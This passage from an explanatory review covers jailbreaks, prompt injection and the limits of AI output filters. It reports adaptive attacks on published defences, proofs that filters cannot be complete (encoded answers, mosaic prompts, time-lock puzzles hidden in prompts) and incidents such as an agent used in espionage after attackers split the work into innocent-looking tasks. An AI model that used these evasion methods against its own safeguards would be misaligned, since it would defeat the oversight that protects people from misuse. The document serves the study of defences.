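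According to a footnote in the same paper, experts working outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. Nobody in the programme had found one in 569,000 attempts, so specialists may be able to break a system even when paid volunteers have not.

Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the methods that had worked on the previous generation, using Claude Opus 4 and difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first method left the model only slightly better than guessing. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that do less damage to accuracy.

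### Attacks designed for the defence

The 4.4% success rate in Anthropic's automated test came from prompts prepared in advance. Such tests can understate how often attacks succeed when they are tailored to a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks designed for each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

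The researchers used known attack methods. A program proposed candidate inputs, scored the results, kept the best and used them to propose better ones. The researchers did this with gradients, with a model that learned from its successes, and with a search that kept altering promising candidates. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario they faced.

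Two of the defences try to stop prompt injection by changing the model's input. One marks the trusted parts, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks from a standard test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Contest participants produced 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second. A third defence adds an instruction optimised to stop jailbreaks, and the best adaptive attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

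A fixed test measures an average over a list of old attacks, but an attacker only cares about the best attack available. If s(a) is the success rate of attack a, L is the list and A is everything the attacker could try, the two quantities are

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{a \in L} s(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

The first can be close to zero while the second is close to one. The list is also a biased sample, because developers know the published attacks and have usually adjusted their defences until those attacks stop working. A low score may reflect only those adjustments.

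Fixed tests also often leave out attackers who keep trying. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations in which the attacker could react to each answer. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to Cisco, success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a buyer who relied on the first could pick the wrong model. Cisco sells protection for AI systems and has an interest in such findings, but they agree with those of Nasr and colleagues.

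Nasr and colleagues' results are limited evidence about commercial filters. At least six of the 12 defences change the prompt or the model's training instead of using a filter. The researchers also attacked each defence separately, while a large provider can combine several and monitor users' accounts.

The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not what resources that would take. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of chips in 24 hours doesn't offer cryptographic security. That standard is reasonable for a security proof, but a defence that takes a day on a cluster to break is still useful to a provider whose attackers have only a laptop and a few hours.

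This criticism applies less to Anthropic's tests with paid participants than to its automated test, because the participants could study how the filter responded and change their approach. It also applies less to the public demonstration, where participants could adapt in the same way and eventually got past the filter.

### Prices and hours in 2026

Some testers now report how much a jailbreak would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on July 29 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a program that recombines them. It sent several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker with the same program would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests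 in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for hacking; $58 for every field tested |

The two strongest models cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. This supports a limited version of the argument from censorship, since good safeguards can make a jailbreak expensive. But the safeguards on Fable 5 don't protect the public from someone willing to use Grok instead.

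The comparison covers all of each model's safeguards, including refusal training and monitors that read its reasoning, so the results don't reflect the filters alone. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. With an expert attacker, the number of universal jailbreaks rose tenfold for some models. The $14,000 figure is an estimate for one automated method, and a skilled person might find a cheaper method.

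FAR.AI argues that the weaker developers could close the gap by adopting defences their competitors already use, and calls security a choice. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about the leaderboard, introduces FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, as someone who had until recently doubted that anyone could build effective defences against people trying to cause maximum harm.

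The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own experts need to break a model's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk (Davies, 2025), compared two models released six months apart. The experts broke the first in about 10 minutes and the second in 7 hours. They still broke every system they tested. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on who is attacking. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also describes safeguards as improving.

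Protection also varied greatly by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The difference is probably deliberate, since providers concentrate their filters on a few subjects where misuse could be catastrophic. Wider filters would block more honest customers.

Davies also found that a model's scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvement to engineering rather than greater intelligence. Size affects safety partly through capability, so this is further evidence that a large model isn't automatically safe.

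### What a low break rate leaves out

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, has more recent figures, which show how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

| Model | Date of report | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

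Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% success rate per attempt, fifty independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one break. But a break on one request achieves much less than FAR.AI's universal jailbreak, so this rate doesn't contradict the high price of jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In one held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times, or once every 36 messages. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything. Success seems to depend a lot on skill, which helps explain why some people find jailbreaking easy and others conclude that it hardly works.

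Older results from the same competitions show how much the success rate depends on how it is measured. In December 2025, Gray Swan's co-founder Andy Zou described a test of 50 agents from ten developers (*Current State of AI Agent Security*). Participants broke all 50, a success rate of 100% per agent, but only 4% of chats led to a violation. A bank that lets an agent make payments should worry about the per-agent rate, especially if one bad transfer could do serious harm.

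A model can also have a low break rate because it refuses too much. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, is meant to correct for this. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers. Without the second share, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, because such requests have almost no legitimate use.

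The index combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse when faced with common jailbreak techniques. The index is therefore more useful for comparing how models handle ordinary attacks than for predicting what a persistent expert could do.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their providers' APIs, with any filters in place, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate filters. A gap between a closed and an open model in the index may therefore come from the filter rather than the model. To help identify the cause, Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model.

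## Can an output filter be complete, even in principle?

The UK AI Security Institute's experts broke every system they tested. Developers may not have built a good enough filter yet, or it may be that no filter can catch everything. Several published proofs support the second explanation, but each depends on assumptions that real services may not meet.

### Judging a program by what it does

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a rule that lets permitted texts through unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A syntactic filter checks a text for a pattern, such as a word on a list of slurs. A semantic filter checks what the text means, for example whether it would help someone commit a crime.

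Language models often write programs, and the meaning of a program is what it does when it runs. Suppose someone has built a checker that can take any program and report, always correctly, whether it will delete the user's files. A second person could then write this program:

1. Run the checker on this program's own code.
2. If the checker reports "safe", delete the files.
3. If the checker reports "dangerous", stop.

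Whatever the checker reports about this program is wrong, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no semantic filter can reliably judge every program.

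They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A program with b bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ states, so a checker could run it until it stops or repeats a state. But even 1,000 bits allow about 10³⁰¹ states, far too many to try.

The proof rules out a checker that never errs in either direction, but a provider could still block every program it can't verify. Such a filter would block the program above, which would then do nothing, so the only error would be a false alarm. Undecidability therefore doesn't stop a filter from catching every dangerous program, but the filter must also block some safe ones. In a later version of the paper, *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues add that attackers may not be able to reliably find or exploit the undecidable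 cases.

### Any text can be a code

Their next proof does apply to short texts and real computers. Suppose a user tells the model to encode its answer, and the filter receives only the word "BREAD". Decoding it by moving the letters forward 20, 13, 9, 14 and 9 places in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, gives "VENOM". Shifts of 6, 23, 9, 4 and 21 give "HONEY", so the filter can't determine from "BREAD" alone which word was meant.

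The general proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation the user describes. It also assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded, if the user can decode it. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible rule turns one into the other. A filter that reads only the output can therefore never rule out that a permitted text is a forbidden one in encoded form, so it must either allow everything or block everything. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made arithmetic mistakes and might not meet the first assumption, but that models with tools for running code could.

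The proof's weak step is treating every text that could be a code as if it were one. A real filter can estimate how likely that is. If a customer asks for a recipe and the answer is about bread, the answer is almost certainly not a code. The filter needs to read the question to make that judgement, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover filters that read questions and answers together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also leave out filters that read a model's internal numbers, like Anthropic's probe. They doubt that such filters can offer guarantees, but they don't claim it is impossible.

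### Harm assembled from harmless answers

An attacker may not need any forbidden answer. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, the user splits a forbidden task into permitted pieces and puts the answers together afterwards:

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)$$

Here w is the forbidden result, the e's are harmless answers, and S is the structure that combines them. The paper's example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions also appear in ordinary software. The attacker can request each function in a separate conversation, or from a different account or model, so no filter receives the whole program.

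Judging each answer more accurately doesn't help here, because each one is harmless. But the attacker has to know how the answers fit together. Any model will supply the letters of the alphabet, for example, but only someone who already knows a recipe can arrange them into it. Mosaic prompts are therefore more useful to a competent programmer who wants to save time than to a novice who doesn't know what to ask for.

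In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two answers, "yes" and "no". The attacker asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time and reads each answer as a 1 or a 0. A text of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, takes 24,000 requests. This works only if nothing blocks the requests, which have to explain what the model should encode.

### A puzzle the filter has no time to solve

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a filter can use much less computation than the model it guards. Their main proof concerns filters on the user's prompt. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a design from 1996, the maker multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, then chooses a number r and asks for

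$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

which is the remainder after dividing by n. The solver has to square r t times in a row, and as far as anyone knows, extra processors don't speed this up. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

With primes of 7 and 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. If t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, but the maker would need only a few thousand multiplications even with very large primes.

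The attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. Language models use random numbers to pick tokens, so the attacker hides them by generating a prompt with them in place of those numbers. The target model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs too briefly to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the numbers from random ones, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

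The proof shows only that such a model could exist. That model checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, a design that Ball and colleagues admitted in 2025 may be contrived. In the later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they argue that an outsider's filter should work whatever is inside the model, so one counterexample is enough. That argument is reasonable for a regulator who can't inspect the model, but a provider needs a filter only for its own model.

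The filter must also be much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues explain that such proofs usually cover filters limited to about t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the proof would cover filters limited to a million steps, but not one with a hundredth of the model's running time. Running time matters more than the number of parameters because the steps must happen one after another, so a small filter that ran for long enough might solve the puzzle.

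A related theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. The harm is hidden in a puzzle within the answer, and solving the puzzle takes far longer than any practical filter can run. Ball and colleagues compare this with a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The harm becomes clear only once someone carries out the plan. The theorem is less relevant to weapon instructions, because a novice must be able to read them.

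The 2025 version has stronger theorems for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter as powerful as the model can fail. Someone would first have to build that cooperation into the model.

Ball and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts, of which 34% got past Meta's filter Llama Guard and 79% got past Google's ShieldGemma. When they encoded the prompts in various simple ways, 66% to 88% got past Llama Guard and 78% to 92% got past ShieldGemma. This supports the general idea of hiding a request behind some computation, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the theorem's prompts look like ordinary writing, whereas a filter could block encoded prompts just for being unreadable.

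### Whether the cryptography still holds

The main proof assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Neither assumption has been proved.

Events in December 2026 made both worth checking. American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A British official confirmed a new and valid discovery but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

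The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption and signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Ball and colleagues' proofs don't use elliptic curves. Their squaring puzzle uses the same kind of number as RSA, an older encryption method, and anyone who could factor that number could use the puzzle maker's shortcut.

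Valsorda thinks RSA "might" be fine for now. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the NSA still points to RSA with 3,072-bit keys for some uses, but also reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told engineers to treat RSA as affected. Prince later retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines", according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). No public paper explains the elliptic-curve weakness (int08h, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how far it extends.

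Researchers have built time-lock puzzles from RSA numbers and also from a lattice problem called learning with errors. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic published an attack on some lattice systems on November 30. The attack is theoretical and needs a quantum computer, and three accompanying papers support the security of lattice systems. Both assumptions therefore still stand in early December 2026, though the lattice puzzles look safer than those based on squaring. If the assumptions failed, Ball and colleagues would lose their proof, but that wouldn't show that a complete filter exists.

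### Rare is not the same as removed

A filter would matter less if the model itself never produced anything harmful. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal training can't achieve this. They treat a model's probabilities as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

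Training can make the weight α of the bad part tiny. But a prompt works like evidence about which part is writing. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies its odds by roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. The bad part therefore starts to dominate after about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

sentences. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20 and ln(1/α) between 18 and 30. If β is 5 and α is one in a billion, the attacker needs about 4.1 sentences. If α is one in a trillion, the attacker needs 5.5. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds less than a sentence and a half.

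Other defences also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the provider adds a protective system prompt, the attacker's text has to grow roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the provider generates 100 answers and a perfect judge picks the best, the attacker needs ln(100)/β more sentences, which is about 0.9 when β is 5.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory by trying to make Llama 2 13B Chat disagreeable. The theory predicted that this would take about three sentences, which was close to the actual number. Nobody can separate out a real model's bad part, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute.

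Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so training can never remove a text completely. But the theorem also requires a distinct part of the model that behaves badly after any prompt. That is plausible for an attitude such as disagreeableness, but less so for specialist knowledge. No short prompt can bring out an accurate weapon recipe that the model never learned. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks a harmful answer after the model generates it.

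### An incomplete filter can still be expensive to beat

Some of these proofs include an efficient method of attack. In Ball and colleagues' main proof, making a harmful prompt takes about as long as making an innocent one, and Wolf and colleagues produced their prompts by sampling text from a badly behaved model. But the first method needs a target model that solves hidden puzzles, and the second doesn't deal with a separate filter. Neither shows how much effort it takes to beat a real filter on a commercial service. Completeness is also a crude standard, because a filter that misses one harmful answer in a trillion is as incomplete as one that misses half. Testers seriously broke Anthropic's newest filter once in 198,000 attempts, so it is incomplete but still takes effort to beat.

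A provider can also restrict its service so that the proofs' assumptions no longer hold. If a filter passes only K approved answers, each answer carries at most log₂K bits. Extracting a text of b bits then takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{b}{\log_2 K}$$

requests. A bank's assistant with 1,024 approved answers releases at most 10 bits at a time. The 24,000-bit text from the earlier example would take 2,400 requests, or 120 days at 20 requests a day, although an attacker who got the model to compress the text first would need fewer. A free-form answer of 500 tokens can carry about 8,300 bits, so three answers would be enough on a general chatbot.

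Glukhov and colleagues describe a similar system of approved inputs and outputs, and concede that it turns the model into a large lookup table. Even then, the provider would have to check which individually harmless answers become harmful when combined. With 1,000 approved answers, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five.

| Restriction | What it obstructs | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|
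| Blocking text the filter can't read | Encoded requests and answers | Help with encryption and unusual file formats |
| Capping prompt length | Long prompts that bring out rare behaviour | Analysis of long documents |
| Capping requests per account | Harm assembled from many answers | Heavy use by programmers and companies |
| Passing only approved answers | Most of these attacks | Most of what the model can do |

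Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but they estimate that the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make most services useless. Capping the number of requests is more practical if attackers can't easily open more accounts.

The proofs still matter to people who design filters. Ball and colleagues point to a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. People had regarded the weakness as a theoretical edge case until attackers used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Ball and colleagues also report that their own puzzle idea inspired a 2025 attack, in which Fairoze and colleagues used a version of it to jailbreak commercial models from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

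### What a blocked answer gives away

A filter's decision to block or pass a text can itself give an attacker information, although Yao and colleagues expected censorship to limit what an attacker can learn. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has such a filter, which customers can switch on or off.

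If such a filter works perfectly, any sufficiently long passage that gets through was not in the training data. A missing passage is harder to interpret, because the model might not have written it even without the filter. The researchers dealt with this by comparing answers with the filter on and off, or by making the passage so likely that only the filter could plausibly have stopped it. This made membership inference nearly perfect, whereas it barely beats guessing on most models without such a filter.

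They used the method to estimate when GitHub last collected Copilot's training data. They took pieces of code added to a popular project on known dates and tested which ones Copilot would produce with the filter on. It could produce all the sampled code from after October 2021, which suggests that collection ended around then. Some older code also got through or triggered the filter unpredictably, probably because Copilot's filter looks for approximate matches.

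The researchers also recovered private cryptographic keys from the training data of a public model, and show this can work even when the model hasn't memorised the keys. In that case, the filter leaks a secret that the model alone would not reveal.

Yes-or-no answers can be very damaging. The four-letter password from the earlier example can take 456,976 guesses, but only 4 × 26 = 104 if a system confirms each letter separately. The average information in one decision, when the chance of a block is p, is

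$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For a filter that blocks 0.1% of ordinary traffic, this is only about 0.011 bits per request. An attacker can choose requests that have an even chance of a block and get a full bit from each.

Filters that compare requests from different customers can also leak information. Debenedetti and colleagues show that an attacker can use some of these filters to learn what other people have asked. Providers try to stop distillation by looking for coordinated accounts, and these checks could create a similar leak if customers can see the results.

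Censorship therefore hides the blocked text from an attacker, but it can also reveal information about what the filter protects. The damage depends on what the filter checks against. A weapons filter reveals roughly where its limits are, which helps people write jailbreaks but exposes nobody's records. A filter that compares answers with private files can reveal what those files contain.

A safeguard can be worth keeping even if it leaks information. Debenedetti and colleagues found a related leak in software that deletes duplicates from training data, but still advise developers to use the software because models readily memorise repeated text.

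## Which attacks occur in real use, and which models the barriers protect

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, sometimes with the provider's permission. Apart from the reported distillation campaigns, evidence of attacks by anyone else comes mostly from providers' threat reports, security companies and registers of software flaws. Some of these sources describe crimes, while others describe weaknesses that researchers found first and that may never have harmed anyone.

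### What attackers have done

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got past Claude's refusals partly by splitting the operation into tasks that looked innocent, much like the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues had described two years earlier. The agent sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

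Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used the same agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000.

Some products have had alarming prompt injection flaws, though it is often unclear whether anyone exploited them. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's e-mail and documents. A single e-mail could get past a Microsoft filter meant to catch injected commands and make Copilot leak private data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) and said that it had affected no customers. Chu treats a similar case, the ShadowPrompt flaw in a browser extension for Claude, as confirmation that attackers actively exploit agents, but a flaw shows only that an attack was possible.

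Attackers have also tampered with the software around models. In July 2025, someone inserted an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q, a programming assistant. Amazon said no customers lost anything. In August, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malicious code searched programmers' computers for passwords and keys, partly by prompting AI agents already installed there, and posted what it found on GitHub. The security company Wiz counted more than a thousand valid GitHub access tokens in the leaked data.

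The evidence for poisoned text is more disputed. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* that four chatbots did so in only 5% of answers. They attributed those cases to a shortage of better sources on the topics. NewsGuard had asked about claims it knew the network was spreading, which may explain much of the gap. Chatbots also search the web while they answer, so neither result shows that the articles changed any model's weights.

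| Case | What the attacker gained | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Entry to a few organisations | Refusal training; monitoring, which ended the campaign |
| EchoLeak | Nothing known | A filter on incoming text, which failed |
| Amazon Q | Nothing known | Checks on changes to the code, which failed |
| Nx | Passwords, keys and tokens | Security of the package's release process, which failed |
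| Pravda network | Some repetition of its claims | The chatbots' choice of sources |

The attackers didn't need to know the models' weights, so size and secrecy stopped none of these attacks. The methods also required fairly few resources, as Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted. But the cases weaken the broader suggestion that attacks on machine learning stay in the laboratory. In the espionage case, Anthropic eventually noticed the activity and banned the accounts, which a provider can do only if the attacker uses its service.

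### Attacks with no known victim

Several attacks from the literature seem to have no publicly documented criminal use. They include recovering the last layer of a closed model, membership inference against a language model, gradient search against a commercial service, and planting a backdoor in a commercial model's pretraining data.

How much this silence proves depends on how likely an attack is to become public. Suppose the victim or provider detects a share d of attacks and publishes a share r of those it detects. If N independent attacks take place, the chance of seeing no reports at all is

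$$(1-dr)^N$$

If d is 1% and r is 10%, even 3,000 attacks have a 5% chance of producing no report.

Both shares probably understate some of these attacks. A backdoor does nothing visible until someone uses the trigger. Membership inference uses requests that look ordinary, and the owner of the text never learns of it. Attacks on downloaded models are even harder to count, because no provider sees them. Threat reports therefore describe misuse of closed services much better than misuse of open-weight models.

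Publication is also patchy. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. He adds that developers dispute the severity of findings and don't guarantee that they will act on them. Companies share some findings only with each other. *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exchange information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.

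Academic surveys can miss even published cases. Chu's search excluded talks at hacker conferences, companies' security notices and reports by professional testers. The survey includes the espionage campaign and ShadowPrompt only because papers Chu had already found led to them.

A lack of public reports is better evidence that an attack isn't happening when the attack is hard to hide. For example, extracting the last layer of a large model with the method of Carlini and colleagues takes millions of unusual requests, which a provider could easily spot in its logs. The provider would still have to disclose the attack for the public to learn of it.

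### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without sending the model any requests. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether someone who sees only a user's encrypted traffic can work out what the user is asking about. The eavesdropper might work for an internet provider or a government, or share the user's Wi-Fi.

The attack relies on two ordinary features of chat services. Services send each piece of an answer as soon as the model writes it, so the user doesn't have to wait. Encryption hides the content of each piece but not its length:

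$$\text{size of encrypted message} = \text{size of original} + C$$

where C is a constant. An answer therefore leaves a trail of message sizes and pauses, and answers on the same topic leave similar trails.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and wrote 100 versions of a question about it with a language model's help. They asked 28 models each version up to 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing alone, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

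They scored the classifiers on recall, the share of money-laundering conversations that are flagged, and precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. AUPRC combines the two by averaging precision over all levels of recall, and guessing would score about 50%. The last column below projects precision to a setting where only one conversation in about 10,000 is about money laundering.

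| Model and service | AUPRC | Tokens per message | Projected precision at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 1.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, from OpenAI | 98.6% | 1.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, from Microsoft | 93.4% | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 97.8% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 97.7% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 17.7 | 1.0% |
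| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 2.2 | 0.1% |

The two Llama models leaked equally, although one is fifty times the size of the other. GPT-4o-mini leaked less from Microsoft's servers than from OpenAI's. Secret weights and output filters make no difference to this attack, since the eavesdropper never reads the answer.

Twelve of the 28 models scored above 98%, and 17 had a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall. The second result is much less certain than it looks. If f is the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier wrongly flags and r is its recall, then

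$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000f}$$

For four models, the projected precision drops from 100% to exactly 10.5% when recall rises from 20% to 50%. One false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce that figure. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean no false alarms in roughly 2,300 questions. The true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.13%, which would make the precision at 20% recall only 1.5%.

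Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that the precision figures are projections limited by the volume and variety of its data, but it still called the threat practical. An eavesdropper could improve on the test by collecting more training data, which made McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers better, or by watching the same person for weeks and waiting for several suspicious conversations. But the researchers tested only single questions on one topic, and real traffic is more varied.

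They tried three fixes on GPT-4o-mini, which they chose partly because it was unusually hard to protect. Adding text of random length to each message lowered the AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, though grouping worked much better for most other models. Inserting fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but typically required two to three times as much traffic.

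An attack can score 93% and still have low precision. In the main test, the Microsoft version of GPT-4o-mini scored 93.4%, but its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall. Microsoft's judgement that its fix, the random text, removes the practical risk therefore seems reasonable for the attacks known in 2025.

McDonald and Bar Or warned 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes by October, some others declined, and several never replied. Users can protect themselves with a VPN or by choosing a service that sends the whole answer at once.

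Whisper Leak is one of several such attacks. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, also quotes research in which an attacker extracted confidential text from a service's data store at more than 25 tokens a second. It is almost impossible to know whether anyone uses these methods. An eavesdropper only listens, so neither the user nor the provider has anything to report.

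### Models that anyone can download

An attacker can run an open-weight model without an output filter. The model's refusal training is then the main protection, and tests of a leading Chinese model suggest that this training can be very weak.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. With any of three simple jailbreaks, it complied with 98 to 100% of requests in every field.

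| Jailbreak | Average success | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, reused unchanged | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| New jailbreak, first method | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| New jailbreak, second method | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

DeepSeek's jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Cunningham and colleagues had found that two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 badly damaged its answers to science questions, so an attacker can't count on every jailbroken model staying this capable.

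Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own API, not a downloaded copy, so their attack also got past any protections the company ran there. DeepSeek could add a filter to its service, but it can't change copies already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on one of them will keep working.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also by FAR.AI, the best closed models resisted attacks far better, but the two weakest models, both closed, cost less than $300 to break.

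An earlier DeepSeek model, R1, did no better. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 worked. The two tests used different prompts, so comparing them can't measure progress precisely, but there is little sign of progress.

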